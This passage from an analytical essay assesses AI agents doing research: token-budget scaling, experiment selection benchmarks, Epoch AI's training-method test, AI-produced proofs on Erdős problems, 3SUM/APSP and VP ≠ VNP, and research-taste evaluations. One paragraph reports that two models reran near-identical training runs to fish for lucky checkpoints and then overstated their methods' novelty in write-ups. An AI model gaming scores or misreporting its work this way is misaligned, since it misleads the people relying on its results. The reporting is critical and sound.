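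| Task | Method | 250,000 tokens | 500,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database log | PrimeScientist | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Database log | AutoResearch | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Attention calculation | PrimeScientist | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Attention calculation | AutoResearch | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Cryptographic hash | PrimeScientist | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
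| Cryptographic hash | AutoResearch | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Quadrupling the budget raised PrimeScientist's reward by more than a third on the first task and had no effect on either method on the second. On the third, nearly all the improvement came between 500,000 and 750,000 tokens, as it would if the task required a minimum amount of effort. But repeated searches on that task gave such different results that the jump could be luck.

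How an agent divides its effort can matter as much as the total. On a task about whether language models express consistent values, PrimeScientist kept improving after AutoResearch had stalled, and finished with a score of 0.89 against 0.73, though each method ran only one search. Over 12 tasks in which agents had to rediscover published findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.77 and AutoResearch 0.70, but one task accounted for more than half of the difference. On six programming tasks that Yu and colleagues repeated three times, both methods averaged 0.436.

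The more consistent finding is that PrimeScientist needed fewer attempts, about half as many on the 12 research tasks and a quarter fewer on the six programming tasks. But planning also takes computation, accounting for 38 percent of the tokens in one breakdown.

### Choosing experiments

Better researchers gain more from extra effort. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight secret AI research tasks. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for every participant. Each run had 40 hours on one chip. Only 21 percent of GPT-5's runs improved further after the first 30 hours, compared with 43 percent for the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

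They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, the model would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40. A run cost $282 on average with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

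In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn set the amount of effort themselves. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which raised the cost by 53 percent and made the model an estimated 1.38 times as efficient. The range for this estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement, but efficiency rose steadily across the four levels of thinking they tried.

None of the 540 classified final submissions contained a component new to the literature, and the human experts didn't invent anything either. Most people and most of the stronger runs combined published techniques. These tasks therefore show that models can choose and combine known methods well, but provide little evidence about whether they can invent new ones.

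### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, which trains a model on feedback from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

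Both models spent part of their budget rerunning almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models then made their methods sound newer and more useful than they were. Chen and colleagues caught the same trick, which made up two-thirds of the cheating they found, in 2.4 percent of methods overall. An agent's effort can therefore produce apparent progress, much as unequal tuning did in metric learning.

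Models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still failed to match its results. This suggests that carrying out a good idea was also difficult.

Epoch AI's choice of a human method that had worked puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Nobody knows how many human teams tried to improve training in the same period and failed. A fairer standard would be the typical result of a human team with the same budget. The comparison also covers only one task.

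Producing more ideas may not help much either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected over 90,000 research proposals from AI agents and compared them with what human researchers in four areas later published. The agents found many of the same directions but were worse at turning them into specific approaches. Resemblance to human work is a questionable standard because it penalises original ideas, but experts who did not know which proposals came from AI also gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper.

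### How far the results apply to people

These experiments mostly varied how long agents worked or how they chose what to do. A direct test of the headcount argument would give the same problem to 5, 50 and 500 agents and measure how much faster the larger groups made progress. At least for agents, that would estimate λ, the exponent on the number of researchers in the idea production function.

The answer might still be different for people. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same choices, as the agents working on sycophancy did, so 100 copies probably duplicate more work than 100 people would. But agents can read every result within minutes and have no careers to protect. The agents in these experiments also worked for only hours or days on small models, whereas researchers in a field can work on a problem for decades and change their methods, tools and even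 their definition of the problem.

### Erdős problems and famous conjectures

One test uses mathematics problems that people had already failed to solve. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of them. Some are famous, but many have received little attention.

In early 2026, a Google DeepMind team led by Tony Feng reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that it had tried 700 Erdős problems that the list marked as open. The team settled 13 of them, or 1.9 percent. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature that the list had missed, leaving five apparently new solutions, or 0.7 percent. Mathematicians graded 200 of the system's candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but 50 of those answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended.

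The team concluded that the 13 problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. This supports Woods and Ace's point that a lack of solutions means little when hardly anyone has tried. Models have improved a lot since then, so the share would probably be higher today.

Later in 2026, AI also settled questions that people had failed to settle despite a large effort. One was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. Researchers had made small improvements, but the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists relied on both to argue that many other problems could not be solved much faster.

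*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. These improvements are too small to make anyone's software noticeably faster. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1 percent of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead.

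The second result concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To calculate it, one takes every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiplies the chosen numbers, and adds up the products. A 20 by 20 grid has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which makes a fast calculation possible. Since the late 1970s, mathematicians had tried to prove that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this statement on November 23, 2026, with versions that a computer can check.

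After decades of failing to find much faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, researchers made it a working assumption that none existed, which turned out to be wrong. The same reasoning was correct about the permanent. Nobody had found a fast way to calculate it, and the proof established that there isn't one. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that a proof was out of reach just because generations of mathematicians had not found it.

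As with neural networks, the long record of failure was mostly evidence about the methods people had tried. The model of unknown difficulty measures effort in researcher-years, which become a poor unit when a new kind of researcher appears. But the human effort was probably not wasted, since the AI models had learned mathematics from papers by people who had worked on such problems.

Two companies released proofs of the same long-standing conjecture on the same day, which fits the case for general progress. But these are famous successes, and companies have less reason to announce the problems their models failed to solve. Feng's team reported how many problems it had tried. Without such a count for famous conjectures, we cannot use the 2026 proofs to estimate how likely the next one is to be solved.

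### Problems where progress is hard to judge

A computer can check a proof, and Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after every attempt, but much research offers neither kind of feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers supplied the right answers, but at first they agreed with each other only about 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion of the disagreements, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a clear difference in score. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77 percent.

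The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models that November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. These models were far ahead of earlier ones on most other benchmarks, so general progress does not seem to have helped much on this test, though the test is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

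Poor judgement limits the benefit of extra effort. Suppose that agents write 128 proposals, one of which is clearly the best, and a judge picks a winner through a knockout tournament of seven rounds. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time in each comparison picks the best proposal about 3 percent of the time. At 77 percent accuracy, the chance is about 16 percent. With only 16 proposals and four rounds, the chances rise to about 13 and 35 percent. A larger pool may contain a better proposal, but the judge is less likely to pick it.

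Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar effect when they hid the scoring rule on four of their tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The second figure also probably understates how the model compares with people, because the experts could see their scores.

A score does not guarantee progress, since the models in Epoch AI's test had one and still failed. Their score was noisy and each training run was expensive, so each attempt gave them less information than a proof checker gives a mathematician. They also had to come up with something new, whereas the agents working on sycophancy could refine a published method.

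According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. On problems without a reliable score, a laboratory that buys more agents will therefore also need more people who can assess their work.
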